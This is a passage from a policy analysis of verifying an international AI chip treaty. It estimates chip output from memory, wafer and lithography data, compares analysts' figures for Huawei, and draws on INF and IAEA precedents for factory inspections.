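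The World Trade Organization is another model. China joined in December 2001, and Taiwan followed three weeks later as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Territories that run their own trade policy can join, so Beijing could accept Taiwan's membership without recognizing it as a state. This arrangement would suit a chip treaty fairly well, because the treaty body would mainly want Taiwan's customs records. Chips installed on the island could also have a separate entry. Otherwise Beijing might insist on including them in China's declaration, although it has no way to count them.

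China agreed to the WTO arrangement more than twenty years ago, when its relations with Taiwan were different, and it may not want to give Taiwan a formal role in an agreement on AI. But excluding Taiwan would hurt China more than it would hurt the United States, because without Taiwan's export records, China would have to rely mostly on American companies and the American government to learn how many chips are in American data centers.

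## Estimating a state's chip output from parts and machines

If a state makes its own AI chips, other states may still be able to estimate how many. A factory can't make more chips than its parts and machines allow, and foreign companies often supplied some of both. This kind of estimate gives a maximum, which foreign export reports can't provide.

### Calculating a ceiling

Memory gives the simplest calculation:

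chips ≤ memory stacks available ÷ stacks per chip

The calculation for processor dies has to allow for the ones that don't work. Engineers call the share that pass their tests the yield:

chips ≤ wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

If nobody outside the state knows how many wafers its fabs process, the number of lithography machines sets a limit on that:

wafers ≤ machines × exposures per machine ÷ exposures per wafer

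A chip needs both memory and dies, so the smallest result is the binding limit.

Suppose State B buys its memory abroad, and the sellers report shipping it 4.8 million stacks during the year. Each chip uses eight stacks, so State B can make at most 600,000 chips. Its fabs processed about 40,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. If 60 percent of the dies work and each chip needs two, that is enough for 720,000 chips. Its lithography machines could have handled 100,000 wafers, enough for 1.8 million chips. Memory sets the lowest of these three limits, so State B's closing stock can't be higher than 1,250,000 chips.

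State B declared 500,000 chips, which is below the limit. But those chips contain only 4 million memory stacks, so the treaty body can ask what happened to the other 800,000. State B might answer that 17 percent of its chips failed during packaging, since a failed package usually ruins the memory attached to it. TSMC's established packaging lines lose only 1 to 5 percent, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei loses 20 percent, so State B's answer could be true, and inspectors would have to ask for the scrap to check it.

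### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates the parts that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It calculates these from the number of chips each company sold and the parts in each chip, then compares the totals with the world's supply of those parts. A treaty body would instead estimate chips from parts, but it would need the same supply figures.

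TSMC does not say how many wafers it makes, but it does report its revenue from each manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025, its 3-nanometer process, the most advanced one that AI chips then used, brought in $8.01 billion. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $20,000 a wafer, which gives about 400,000 wafers. It considers prices from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible, which would give from about 471,000 wafers down to 364,000. That range spans 107,000 wafers, enough for almost 2 million chips like State B's. Epoch AI then divides the 400,000 wafers by TSMC's share of the world's capacity, which it puts at about 90 percent, to get a world total of 445,000.

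SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has its own estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer output:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 wafers | 215,000 wafers | 13% |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |

Epoch AI's figure is higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters, possibly because Epoch AI uses one price all year while TSMC's mix of customers and products changes. Dividing TSMC's revenue by the SemiAnalysis figures gives prices between about $20,800 and $22,700. In two of the quarters, the price is slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range.

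Epoch AI measures the supply of high-bandwidth memory in dollars, starting from Micron's figures for the world market, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It splits these totals into quarters by dividing SK Hynix's or Micron's revenue from this memory by that company's estimated market share. TSMC publishes no figures for its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and assumes steady growth in between.

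The estimate also has to account for the delay between production and sale. TSMC finishes the dies about ten weeks before a chip is sold, and packaging begins about eight weeks before. Some chips stay unsold for much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds them to the quarters in which it thinks TSMC made them. A treaty body would need to do the same, because unsold chips are still part of some state's stock.

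Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Assuming a shorter delay between making a die and selling the chip, the shares are 90 percent for memory, 87 percent for packaging and 10 percent for dies.

### Why memory and packaging give tighter limits

Phones, laptops and networking equipment use advanced logic dies. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. By contrast, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging go almost entirely into AI chips, so a state could divert little of either from other products.

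Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers in 2025, and that the four designers left about 3.4 million of them to other customers. At State B's rate of 18 chips per wafer, those wafers could have supplied dies for about 60 million AI chips. The designers left only about $3.5 billion worth of memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, which would cost $4,320 at $15 a gigabyte, so this was enough for about 800,000 chips. On this rough calculation, an outsider who knew only the wafer figures could not rule out tens of millions of secret chips, but one who also knew the memory figures could rule out nearly all of them.

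Even 800,000 overestimates what anyone could have hidden, because the leftover also includes memory for companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Microsoft and Huawei, as well as unsold stock and errors in the estimates. Epoch AI estimates about a 5 percent chance that the four designers it tracks used more memory in 2025 than the world supplied. Since that is impossible, the figure gives some idea of how large the errors could be.

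The leftover did reveal the stockpiling by Chinese companies in late 2024, when it reached about $2.65 billion in one quarter. In the next quarter, with new US export controls in force, it fell from more than a third of the world's supply to 15 percent. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent those companies 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte, those stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, only part of the $2.65 billion. The rest would have bought enough memory for another 500,000 to 900,000 Huawei chips, and the public figures do not show where it went.

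These estimates also arrive late. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still had data only through the end of 2025. A treaty body checking quarterly declarations would want the memory makers' own delivery records.

### Counting lithography machines

Lithography machines are easier to count than wafers because so few exist. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview that about 300 of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines were in use, according to notes by Kandek (2026). By his figures, supplying a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Those wafers need about 2 million exposures, enough to occupy 3.5 machines for a year.

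The 300 machines could therefore supply about 86 gigawatts of new data centers a year if they made nothing else. They also make phone processors and ordinary memory, so the true figure is much lower, and the ceiling is a poor guide to any one year's output. The ceiling is more useful for ruling out sudden growth. ASML ships about 70 of these machines a year and may reach 100 by 2030, according to the summary of Patel's argument in *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). A state that has none can't secretly build a large modern chip industry within a year or two.

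China has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so a count of them would put its AI chip output at zero. But China's SMIC uses older immersion machines instead, exposing the finest layers several times. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) described an older ASML model that China could legally buy as "perfectly capable" of making 7-nanometer logic. The older machines also make many other kinds of chips, so a treaty body would have to count all the machines and then estimate how much of their time went to AI processors.

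### Rival estimates of Huawei's output

Analysts agree fairly well about TSMC's wafers but much less about Huawei's chips:

| Source | Chips made in 2025 | Chips made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | |
| McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
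| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure, from June 2025, was the most it thought Huawei could make that year. McGuire reports both that figure and the one from people familiar with Huawei's plans in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). He was arguing for strict export controls and used the high case to show that even 2 million chips would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, so that case is not a forecast. He also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But in their report, Patel and colleagues forecast nearly the same range for 2026, so McGuire may have mistaken the year or used an older estimate.

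Much of the disagreement about 2025 concerns the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through an intermediary. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million and think Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025. They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and almost 500,000 of the smaller 910B. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in those chips and that TSMC made the rest. An analyst who looked only at Chinese fabs could correctly estimate a very low output while Huawei finished several times as many chips.

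The 2026 estimates differ mainly in which memory they count. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The 910C uses eight, so that is enough for 250,000 chips. They assumed that the foreign stockpile would be gone and that nobody would smuggle in more. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips include several other sources of memory:

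- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, probably from CXMT
- 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained from smugglers in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with memory smuggled in 2026

For Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is very close to that of Patel and colleagues, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will put this memory into its newer Ascend 950DT, which needs only four stacks, so its estimate implies roughly half as much memory as theirs. If CXMT does make 2 million stacks and Huawei puts them all into the newer chip, the ceiling rises to 500,000 chips. A treaty body would therefore need to know each chip's design as well as the number of stacks.

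These figures cover only Huawei, not all of China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, was aiming to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory goes to companies other than Huawei. Under its other assumptions, that quarter would be enough for only about 70,000 chips like the 950DT. To reach its target, Cambricon would have to find most of its memory elsewhere or use a slower kind.

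### Stockpiles and yields

Stockpiled parts make it hard to estimate how many chips were made in a given year. Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million foreign memory stacks by the end of 2024, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, but sales records don't show when Huawei used them. Epoch AI estimates how many Huawei had left by subtracting the number it used from the number it received. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of them to make about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left. With similar losses in 2026, that is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

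The packaging yield has a large effect on the estimate. The remaining memory would be enough for about 410,000 chips if a tenth of the packages failed, but only 150,000 if three-tenths failed. The difference is more than twice the 100,000 chips that State B hid.

In its estimate of 430,000 chips, Epoch AI also assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the memory stockpile for 2026. It estimates the amount of smuggled memory from the monthly revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that allegedly supplied the smugglers. It counts any revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled memory, converts that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each, and calls the result highly speculative.

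The timing of growth matters even more for memory that CXMT makes itself. Forecasts had CXMT raising its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a finished chip appears five months after work on the memory wafer starts. Without these two assumptions, its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be nearly a million.

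The yield of processor dies is also uncertain, especially for large ones. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random, the relationship is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of these dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 percent for the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimeter dies in the Ascend 950 series. The 70 percent is an assumption, so the yields calculated from it are no more certain.

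Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to raise yield. McGuire notes that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make advanced processors in quantity. Both explanations fit Huawei's announcements, but they lead to quite different estimates of SMIC's 2025 output.

Uncertainty about SMIC's die output hardly affects the ceiling for 2026, because memory limits Huawei to far fewer chips than SMIC could supply dies for. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and a wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. At a yield of 35 percent and two dies per chip, SMIC could supply dies for about 18 million chips a year if it made nothing else, or almost 9 million at half that yield. If Chinese companies get enough memory, though, the number of chips will depend on SMIC's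 yield and on how many wafers it diverts from phone chips, and outsiders know little about either.

### When Chinese companies replace foreign suppliers

Some treaty proposals rely on the small number of companies in the supply chain, which Koopmanschap and Barten think makes production monitoring feasible. Scher and colleagues agree and would start by monitoring memory, dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with important inputs such as lithography machines. The argument works well for Nvidia's chips but less well for China, where companies are developing their own versions of the parts and machines they used to buy from abroad.

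Memory is changing fastest. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, about a fifth of its total output. The rest would be ordinary memory for phones and computers, but CXMT could convert more of those production lines to high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues think China could use less than half of CXMT's capacity to make tens of millions of stacks a year, enough for several million AI chips. Memory would then be almost as poor a guide to AI chip output as wafers are now. The delivery records would also belong to a Chinese company, so the Chinese government could decide what they showed.

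Huawei also uses less high-bandwidth memory by making some chips with slower memory. The 750,000 such chips in Epoch AI's estimate are Ascend 950PRs, whose memory is probably similar to LPDDR, a kind common in phones. The 950PR moves data in and out of memory at 40 percent of the 950DT's speed. Huawei sells it mainly for reading users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answers does. But it has the same processor dies as the 950DT and would count the same in H100-equivalents. A treaty body that calculated Huawei's output from high-bandwidth memory alone would miss half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

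Scher and colleagues expect chip designs to change and describe large high-bandwidth memory as a sign of current AI chips. A treaty could allow for such changes by defining an AI chip by its processing power, whatever memory it has, but the treaty body would still lack a useful upper limit on a state's output. It would have to calculate that limit from CXMT's output of phone memory, which is enough for far more AI chips than anyone thinks Huawei makes.

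Foreign records of chipmaking machines will become less complete too. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion worth of machines, partly to use in its own factories and partly to copy. The Chinese company SMEE may begin producing immersion lithography machines in volume in late 2026 or early 2027, according to a forecast in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026*. ASML would have no record of those machines. Its old sales records would still be useful for several years, because SMIC will presumably keep using its ASML machines, but the records would give only a minimum for China's capacity.

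Product plans can also change faster than the estimates. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The company also admitted that it could not make enough chips. This is consistent with parts being the limit, but an earlier 960 would change how many stacks and dies go into each chip.

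### Where the published figures come from

Epoch AI checks its results against other analysts' estimates, and many agree closely. It estimates that AMD used about 55,000 packaging wafers in 2025, while the bank JP Morgan put the figure at 52,000. It estimates 81,000 for Google, compared with 80,000 from one research firm and 96,000 from JP Morgan, whose figure may include chips for other customers. But these analysts read many of the same company accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. If TSMC misstated its revenue from a process, everyone who started from that revenue would make the same mistake.

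US export controls provided a better test. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips it could no longer sell to China. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports of how many were left unsold. The dollar figure still came from Nvidia, but the test suggests Epoch AI's cost estimates are about right, at least for that chip.

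The estimates for China depend even more on a few sources. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's memory production, and both put the stockpile at 13 million stacks. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about either, Epoch AI probably is too. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 matches the 1.5 million chips that the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship that year, but the *Journal*'s figure reflects Huawei's own plans.

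Huawei's sales forecast is harder to reconcile with 1.5 million chips. The company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, based on orders already received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That works out at $8,000 a chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so the 320,000 chips of that type would bring in $6.4 billion and leave less than $5,000 for each of the others. Huawei may be keeping many chips for its own data centers, selling the rest very cheaply, or making fewer than Epoch AI thinks, and an outsider can't tell which from the revenue figure.

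Companies have so far published these figures for investors and have had no treaty limit to evade. If a treaty capped China's production, Huawei, SMIC and CXMT could stop publishing figures or adjust them, and a treaty body would have only old sales records and analysts' guesses. Estimates for American chips would be less affected as long as the parts came from abroad, because TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung would still have records of what they supplied.

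## Inspecting chip factories

If China's chipmakers stopped publishing figures, other states could still learn their output by sending inspectors to count the chips. The 100,000 chips that State B hid had to pass through a fab and a packaging plant, and an inspector who could watch both would not need a foreign supplier's records. Counting the chips is fairly straightforward, but getting a government to let inspectors in is much harder.

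### What inspectors would count

At State B's fab, inspectors would record how many wafers enter the production line and how many leave it. The figures should fit a balance much like the one for chips:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers

An advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab. State B finishes 40,000 wafers of AI processors a year, so around 10,000 would be unfinished on any reporting date. Inspectors would also have to tell these wafers apart from phone processor wafers, which may go through the same machines. Each chip design has its own set of masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to project the design onto wafers, so inspectors could count the AI processor wafers from a log of the masks each machine used.

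Inspectors could not catch State B by counting wafers alone. With 60 dies on each wafer and two in each chip, 40,000 wafers would be enough for 1.2 million chips if every die worked. State B could explain its declared output of 500,000 by claiming that only 42 percent of the dies passed their tests, when in fact 60 percent did. Inspectors would need to see the test results and preferably the rejected dies.

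At the packaging plant, inspectors would record the memory stacks that arrive, much as drug makers had to report their raw materials after 1931. Then they would count the packages that pass and fail the final tests. Suppose State B again blames packaging failures for its unexplained memory, and claims that 100,000 of its 600,000 chips failed when in fact all of them worked:

| Count for the year | State B's claim | True figures |
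|---|---|---|
| Wafers finished | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Working dies | 1,440,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Memory stacks delivered | 4,800,000 | 4,800,000 |
| Packages that passed | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Packages that failed | 100,000 | 0 |
| Serial numbers issued | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The counts of wafers, dies and memory are the same in both columns. To catch State B, someone has to count the working packages or ask to see the 100,000 failed ones.

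Serial numbers would help if inspectors could compare them with actual chips. One in six of State B's finished chips has no registered number. If inspectors pick finished chips at random, the chance that they find at least one unregistered chip in *n* checks is:

1 − (5/6)^n

Thirteen checks give a 91 percent chance of catching State B, and 25 give a 99 percent chance. These figures assume that State B can't steer the unregistered chips away from the inspectors, for example by packaging them at night. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that inspectors should often arrive at short notice and at random times to prevent cover-ups.

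### Why packaging plants may be the best place to count

If inspectors could watch only one step, packaging would probably be the best choice. Each package that passes its tests is one AI chip, so inspectors wouldn't have to estimate a yield. State B's 600,000 chips come to about 1,600 a day, which people and cameras could count. Packaging lines for AI chips also make little else, so inspectors would have few other products to sort through.

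Packaging is also less sensitive than fabrication. A company's most valuable secrets include how its fab makes such small circuits and how many of the dies work, and an inspector at the packaging plant does not need to see either. Packaging has its own secrets, but inspectors can count finished chips at the end of the line without watching workers join the parts.

However, a state could set up a second packaging plant more easily than a second fab, because packaging does not need the most advanced lithography machines. If State B sent some of its dies and memory to a secret packaging plant, the count at the declared plant would be accurate but would miss the chips packaged in secret. To guard against this, inspectors could compare the number of working dies that leave the fab with the number that reach the declared plant. They would also need another method for chips like Groq's first ones,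 which use no high-bandwidth memory.

### Who would inspect, and what would happen at an unmonitored plant

Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every factory that makes or might make AI chips, and follow each new chip until a company installs it in a declared cluster. The United States and China would also carry out their own checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether inspectors would work for a government or an international organization. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international consortium that would monitor each factory for all the states that want assurance.

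The proposals differ more in what inspectors would record. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This would be cheap, but State B's machines could have made 1.8 million chips, so the estimate would not expose the 100,000 that State B hid. Scher and Thiergart want human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, along with a record of everyone who handles a chip on its way to the data center. Baker would measure production with instruments on the machines or their power supply, check the plant's purchases of materials, and watch the gates for undeclared shipments. Scher and colleagues leave their methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

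Some of the best-known work on AI verification focuses on data centers rather than chip factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on what chips compute once they are installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) does the same, but also lists hidden collections of chips among the problems that states must solve. Three of its six verification methods rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Those methods would suit a chip factory, where many employees know roughly how much the plant makes.

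Scher and colleagues propose the strictest rule, under which a plant that nobody can monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body declared that acceptable monitoring was in place. This would remove much of the benefit of refusing inspectors, but the article does not specify who decides that monitoring is impossible. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. China could therefore presumably block a ruling against SMIC, and the United States could block the approval SMIC needed to restart.

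Inspectors would also have to check that production had stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring, which should work if the whole fab closes. But if SMIC stopped making AI processors and kept making phone processors, the fab would look much the same from outside and use about as much power.

### The missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

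The United States and the Soviet Union once stationed inspectors at each other's missile factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. To check that production had stopped, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants around the clock. These inspections ran from July 1988 until May 2001.

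American inspectors went to a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, so the Soviet Union could have hidden an SS-20 among its SS-25s. Inspectors would face a similar problem at a fab that makes both phone processors and AI processors.

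The American inspectors never entered the factory. They patrolled its perimeter and checked the road and rail traffic that left. If a vehicle was large enough to carry a banned missile, they could measure and weigh it. They could also X-ray missiles leaving the factory and, up to eight times a year, have a missile's canister opened. Scher and colleagues therefore overstate the limits when they write that inspectors could not look inside the vehicles.

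The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. By March 1990 the Americans had installed it, but the two sides still disagreed about how to operate it. Soviet officials then sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors X-ray them. Washington protested, and X-raying began later that month after the two governments reached a compromise. Monitoring survived the dispute and lasted over a decade, partly because the treaty had set up a commission where the two sides could settle such questions.

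Soviet inspectors lived near Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. They had less to look for, because the United States had no legal missile that could easily disguise a Pershing II. The Americans offered Magna largely so that both countries would have a factory inspected.

Baker found that the United States mostly confirmed Soviet and Russian compliance with the treaty, under which the two sides destroyed over 2,600 missiles. Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Missing that missile was not a failure of the factory inspections, because the inspectors at Votkinsk had been there to look for ballistic missiles. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty until December 2009.

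Chips would be harder to watch at a gate than missiles. A missile needs a large truck or a rail car, but a suitcase could hold dozens of packaged chips. Inspectors would not need to find every suitcase, though. To remove 100,000 chips in a year, State B would have to get about 270 a day past the gate, so regular searches of people and vehicles would have a good chance of finding some. Counting chips inside the packaging plant would be more reliable but would require more access than the missile inspectors had.

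### Inspection by voluntary offer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a less encouraging precedent. States without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check it. The treaty recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept any inspections.

Countries such as West Germany and Japan complained during the negotiations that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to admit inspectors to American nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance. All five recognized nuclear-weapon states eventually made similar voluntary offers. China was the last, and its agreement took effect in 1989. Each state gives the IAEA a list of civilian plants and can remove plants from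 the list. The agency inspects only a few of them and draws no conclusion about the rest of the country.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites the IAEA's work in China as a useful precedent. The agency's inspectors work alongside two Chinese bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. This shows that Chinese officials can cooperate with foreign inspectors at sensitive plants, though these are plants China has chosen to offer for inspection.

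A chip treaty could not rely on states to volunteer plants for inspection. State B could let inspectors count all 500,000 chips made at one plant and make the other 100,000 at a plant it had left off the list. A voluntary system makes some sense for nuclear-weapon states because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them keep their weapons, so a complete count of their civilian material would not show whether they were complying. An AI treaty that limited producers' chips would need complete figures from them.

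Iran accepted much closer monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal. Baker notes that inspectors would continuously monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. These sites are more like chip factories than reactors are, because they manufacture equipment. But Iran agreed in return for relief from severe sanctions, and few countries could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

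### Trade secrets, sabotage and cost

Chipmakers would probably object most strongly to the risk of losing trade secrets. TSMC's manufacturing methods are among the most valuable in the industry, and an inspector trained to understand them would also know enough to help a competitor copy them. Even die counts can reveal a fab's yield, which competitors would like to know.

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors access only to what they need for the check. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a host cover sensitive equipment and put away papers during some inspections. At a chip factory, cameras could point only at the end of the packaging line. The treaty body could keep the yields secret and tell other states only whether the totals agreed. These measures would protect TSMC fairly well from its competitors, but less well from an inspector secretly working for one of them.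 States could reduce this risk by rejecting individual inspectors, as the IAEA's rules allow.

Sabotage is a more serious worry at a fab than at most factories because even a brief power disturbance can ruin wafers. A government might also suspect that a foreign camera contained a transmitter, or that an instrument attached to a lithography machine could damage the machine. The INF Treaty let hosts examine inspectors' equipment before use. Inspectors could also bring two identical instruments, let the host choose one to take apart, and then install the other. Measuring electricity outside a machine would be less risky than connecting anything to its controls, but also less precise.

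Harack and colleagues describe a general tradeoff between transparency and security, since the openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure. This tradeoff is probably better for factories than for data centers, because an inspector can count chips before they hold any customer's data or AI models, and other governments usually already know where the big fabs are.

Cost is a weaker objection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants made cutting-edge AI chips in 2024. If each had 30 inspectors, as at Votkinsk, the treaty body would need 600 people. At $500,000 a person, including travel and equipment, they would cost $300 million a year, about what Nvidia took in every eight hours in early 2026. Memory and packaging plants might double or triple the bill, and new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and China would add more. But the IAEA does a larger job. It carried out 2,900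 inspections in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker, and has a network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Scher and colleagues. Production delays could cost chipmakers more than the inspectors' salaries, which is another reason to rely on cameras and gate checks where possible.

### Hidden production lines

An undeclared production line is the most difficult problem because even a perfect count at every declared plant would miss it. Baker distinguishes between extra machines inside a declared fab and a secret fab elsewhere. To find extra machines, inspectors could compare the building with its plans, look for hidden rooms, and check whether the plant buys more chemicals and blank wafers than its declared output requires. To find a secret fab, states would have to rely on satellite images, equipment suppliers' sales records, and the right to demand an inspection of a suspicious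 site.

Nuclear inspections have a much better record at declared sites than at hidden ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's standard inspections. But those inspections repeatedly failed to reveal secret plants. The IAEA investigated undeclared facilities in Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran, and learned of all but Iraq's mainly from intelligence agencies. After Iraq's secret program came to light in 1991, governments negotiated an additional agreement that gave inspectors broader access to undeclared sites.

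A chip factory would be harder to hide than a small laboratory. It needs a large, very clean building, a lot of power and water, and machines that only a few companies make. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking the most advanced lithography machines could prevent secret chip production for years. The method would work less well in China, where SMIC uses older machines.

Employees could report a hidden production line, though Baker, Kulp and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Inspectors would also arrive too late to count any chips that left the factories before the treaty took effect.

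### Why rivals might let each other in

The United States and China might accept inspections that neither would grant to Norway, because each has something the other wants to see. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If China could inspect Intel's plants in return for opening SMIC's, it would get information it could not easily get otherwise. If China refused to open SMIC's plants, the United States could keep Chinese inspectors out of Intel's.

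Importers can't offer such a bargain. Norway, for example, has no AI chip factory to open to inspectors in exchange for a visit to SMIC, and its threat to stay out of the treaty would not worry Beijing much. A large group of importers might have more influence if they refused to join until the producers admitted inspectors, but many of them depend on those producers for chips. The nuclear treaty had the same imbalance, and most of its members got only voluntary offers of inspections from the five nuclear powers.

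Some researchers in both countries also support cooperation. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers from China and the West. The paper argues that verification could help the two countries pursue shared safety commitments with greater confidence in each other. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Factory inspection would presumably count as oversight. The paper recommends that the two sides consider how to develop verification methods both can trust. The researchers think practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of governments and industry.

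The two countries could start small, with a joint trial at one packaging plant in each. Engineers from both sides could build the counting equipment together and try to fool it before anyone relied on the results. The two governments already have a channel for discussing such a trial. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, which announced a public discussion held on November 23, describes both the formal dialogue and the emergency channel as moving forward.

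The exchange would be unequal, however. American inspectors at SMIC could learn a lot about Huawei's output, but Chinese inspectors in Arizona would see only a small share of the chips made for American companies, because most are made in Taiwan. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse inspectors from Beijing, so the treaty body would have to send people from other countries. Trade records already favor China too. Beijing might therefore ask for more than access in return, such as looser controls on chipmaking equipment, which Washington would be reluctant to give.

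The INF Treaty suggests that an unequal exchange can work. The Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile plant at Votkinsk in return for access to a less revealing plant in Utah. But the treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. China would need to value limits on American AI almost as highly as the Soviets valued the removal of those missiles before it let American inspectors stay at SMIC for thirteen years, as they did at Votkinsk.

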